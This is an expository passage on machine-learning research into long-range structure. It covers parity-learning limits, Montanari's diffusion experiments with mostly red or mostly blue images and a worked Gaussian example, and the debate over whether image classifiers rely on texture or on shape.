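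Abbe and Sandon prove that gradient training of any network of reasonable size fails if the cross-predictability shrinks faster than every polynomial as the inputs grow, provided the training uses limited memory for each example or includes some random noise, which can be exponentially small. They need some such condition because exact gradient descent from carefully chosen initial weights can learn parities. The obstacle is therefore ordinary training from a generic starting point, and larger kernels would not remove it. A network can still learn parities of a small fixed number of inputs, for example by computing all possible products in its first layer.

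Training should have somewhere to begin with photographs, because the useful rules in them overlap. The objects in a picture are related to whether it was taken outdoors, which is related to whether the top left pixel is sky blue. A random network is likely to respond at least slightly to that colour, and training can build on that response. Pathfinder seems to lie between photographs and independent coin tosses. Transformers that had learned nothing from the labels of Path-X did well after pretraining to predict hidden pixels. That pretraining would not help with independent coin tosses, because no toss predicts another.

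### Images that are mostly red or mostly blue

Image generation leads to a different failure, where every small region looks right but the whole image is wrong. In *Sampling, Diffusions, and Stochastic Localization*, Montanari (2023) made 512×512 images that were either mostly red or mostly blue, with equal probability and some smooth variation. He trained a diffusion model on them using a convolutional denoiser with two layers of 5×5 kernels, so each output pixel depended on a 9×9 patch. The generated images had plausible colours locally, but the colour was not consistent across the image.

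When the noise is heavy, a 9×9 patch contains too little information to determine the image's colour, and distant patches take on colours independently of each other. Earlier experiments with digits also showed that the whole image is needed at intermediate noise levels.

Montanari worked out a simpler case exactly. Take a row of $n$ pixels,

$$x_i=\sqrt{\alpha}\,g_0+g_i$$

where $g_0$ is a random number shared by the whole row, like the choice between red and blue, and each $g_i$ belongs to one pixel. All are independent Gaussians with variance 1. The average of such a row has variance $\alpha+1/n$. If the denoiser is the best linear one with a window of $w$ pixels, the average of a generated row has variance

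$$\frac{1+w\alpha}{n}$$

With 1,000 pixels, $\alpha=1$ and a window of 9, the variance should be about 1 but comes out as 0.01, so the shared shift has almost disappeared. More training data would not restore it, because this denoiser is already the best one for its window.

Montanari changed the sampling process instead of widening the window. His model tracks a noisy copy of the image's average red, green and blue values alongside the noisy image, scaled up so that the averages emerge sooner. The denoiser is nearly the same. It still uses 5×5 kernels, but it has three more input channels for the averages, 15 channels in the middle instead of 12, and a final step that computes the averages of its output. The new pictures had much stronger long-range correlations, and Montanari proved that a process of this kind converges to the correct distribution in the Gaussian case. An average is the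 coarsest possible copy of an image, so this method is a minimal version of the multi-scale model that produced whole faces from small windows.

In another of his experiments, a fully connected denoiser was trained on lists of 128 numbers from two well-separated clusters, with 70% of the lists in one and 30% in the other. Even with 20,000 examples, the model failed to reproduce this distribution. The ideal denoiser has to switch abruptly between the clusters, and small errors in the position of the switch put many samples in the wrong cluster. Choosing a cluster first and then using a separate denoiser for each gave a better match. Access to the whole image therefore might not have been enough for the red and blue pictures either.

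### Texture or overall shape

For ordinary photographs, the debate about long-range structure has centred on shape. In 2019 Robert Geirhos and colleagues published an experiment using pictures that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with elephant skin. When the answer named one of the two objects, people chose the shape about 96% of the time, while a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet chose it only 22% of the time.

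The network's original preference for texture came largely from its training data rather than its 3×3 kernels. When the researchers trained the same architecture on ImageNet pictures with randomly repainted surfaces, its preference for shape rose to 81%, although neither the kernels nor the depth had changed. The repainted pictures were much harder for networks with small receptive fields, as one would expect if the new textures removed most of the local evidence. Funke and colleagues also note that a network can do well on ImageNet using either shape or texture.

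Tom Burgert and colleagues disputed the 2019 conclusion in 2025. They objected that a picture with two conflicting cues forces a network to choose between them, so the choice is little evidence of how much the network relies on each cue in normal pictures. When they suppressed shape, texture and colour separately, they found that convolutional networks depend mainly on local shape, the arrangement of edges within a small area. They also found that modern training methods and architectures reduce this dependence considerably.

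This disagreement matters less for kernel size than it first appears, because a patch of elephant skin and the curve of a cat's ear both fit in a small window. Both results are consistent with BagNets' success on ImageNet, and neither shows that the networks normally depend on an object's overall outline.

Training a network on pictures that emphasise outlines is not enough to make it use long-range structure. *Contour Integration Underlies Human-Like Vision* (2025) reports control experiments in which networks were trained on photographs reduced to their contours. This had little or no effect on their preference for shape in the cue-conflict test, and the networks trained only on contours showed no bias towards joining separate fragments into an object. A contour drawing still contains ears, wheels and beaks, which a network can recognise one at a time.
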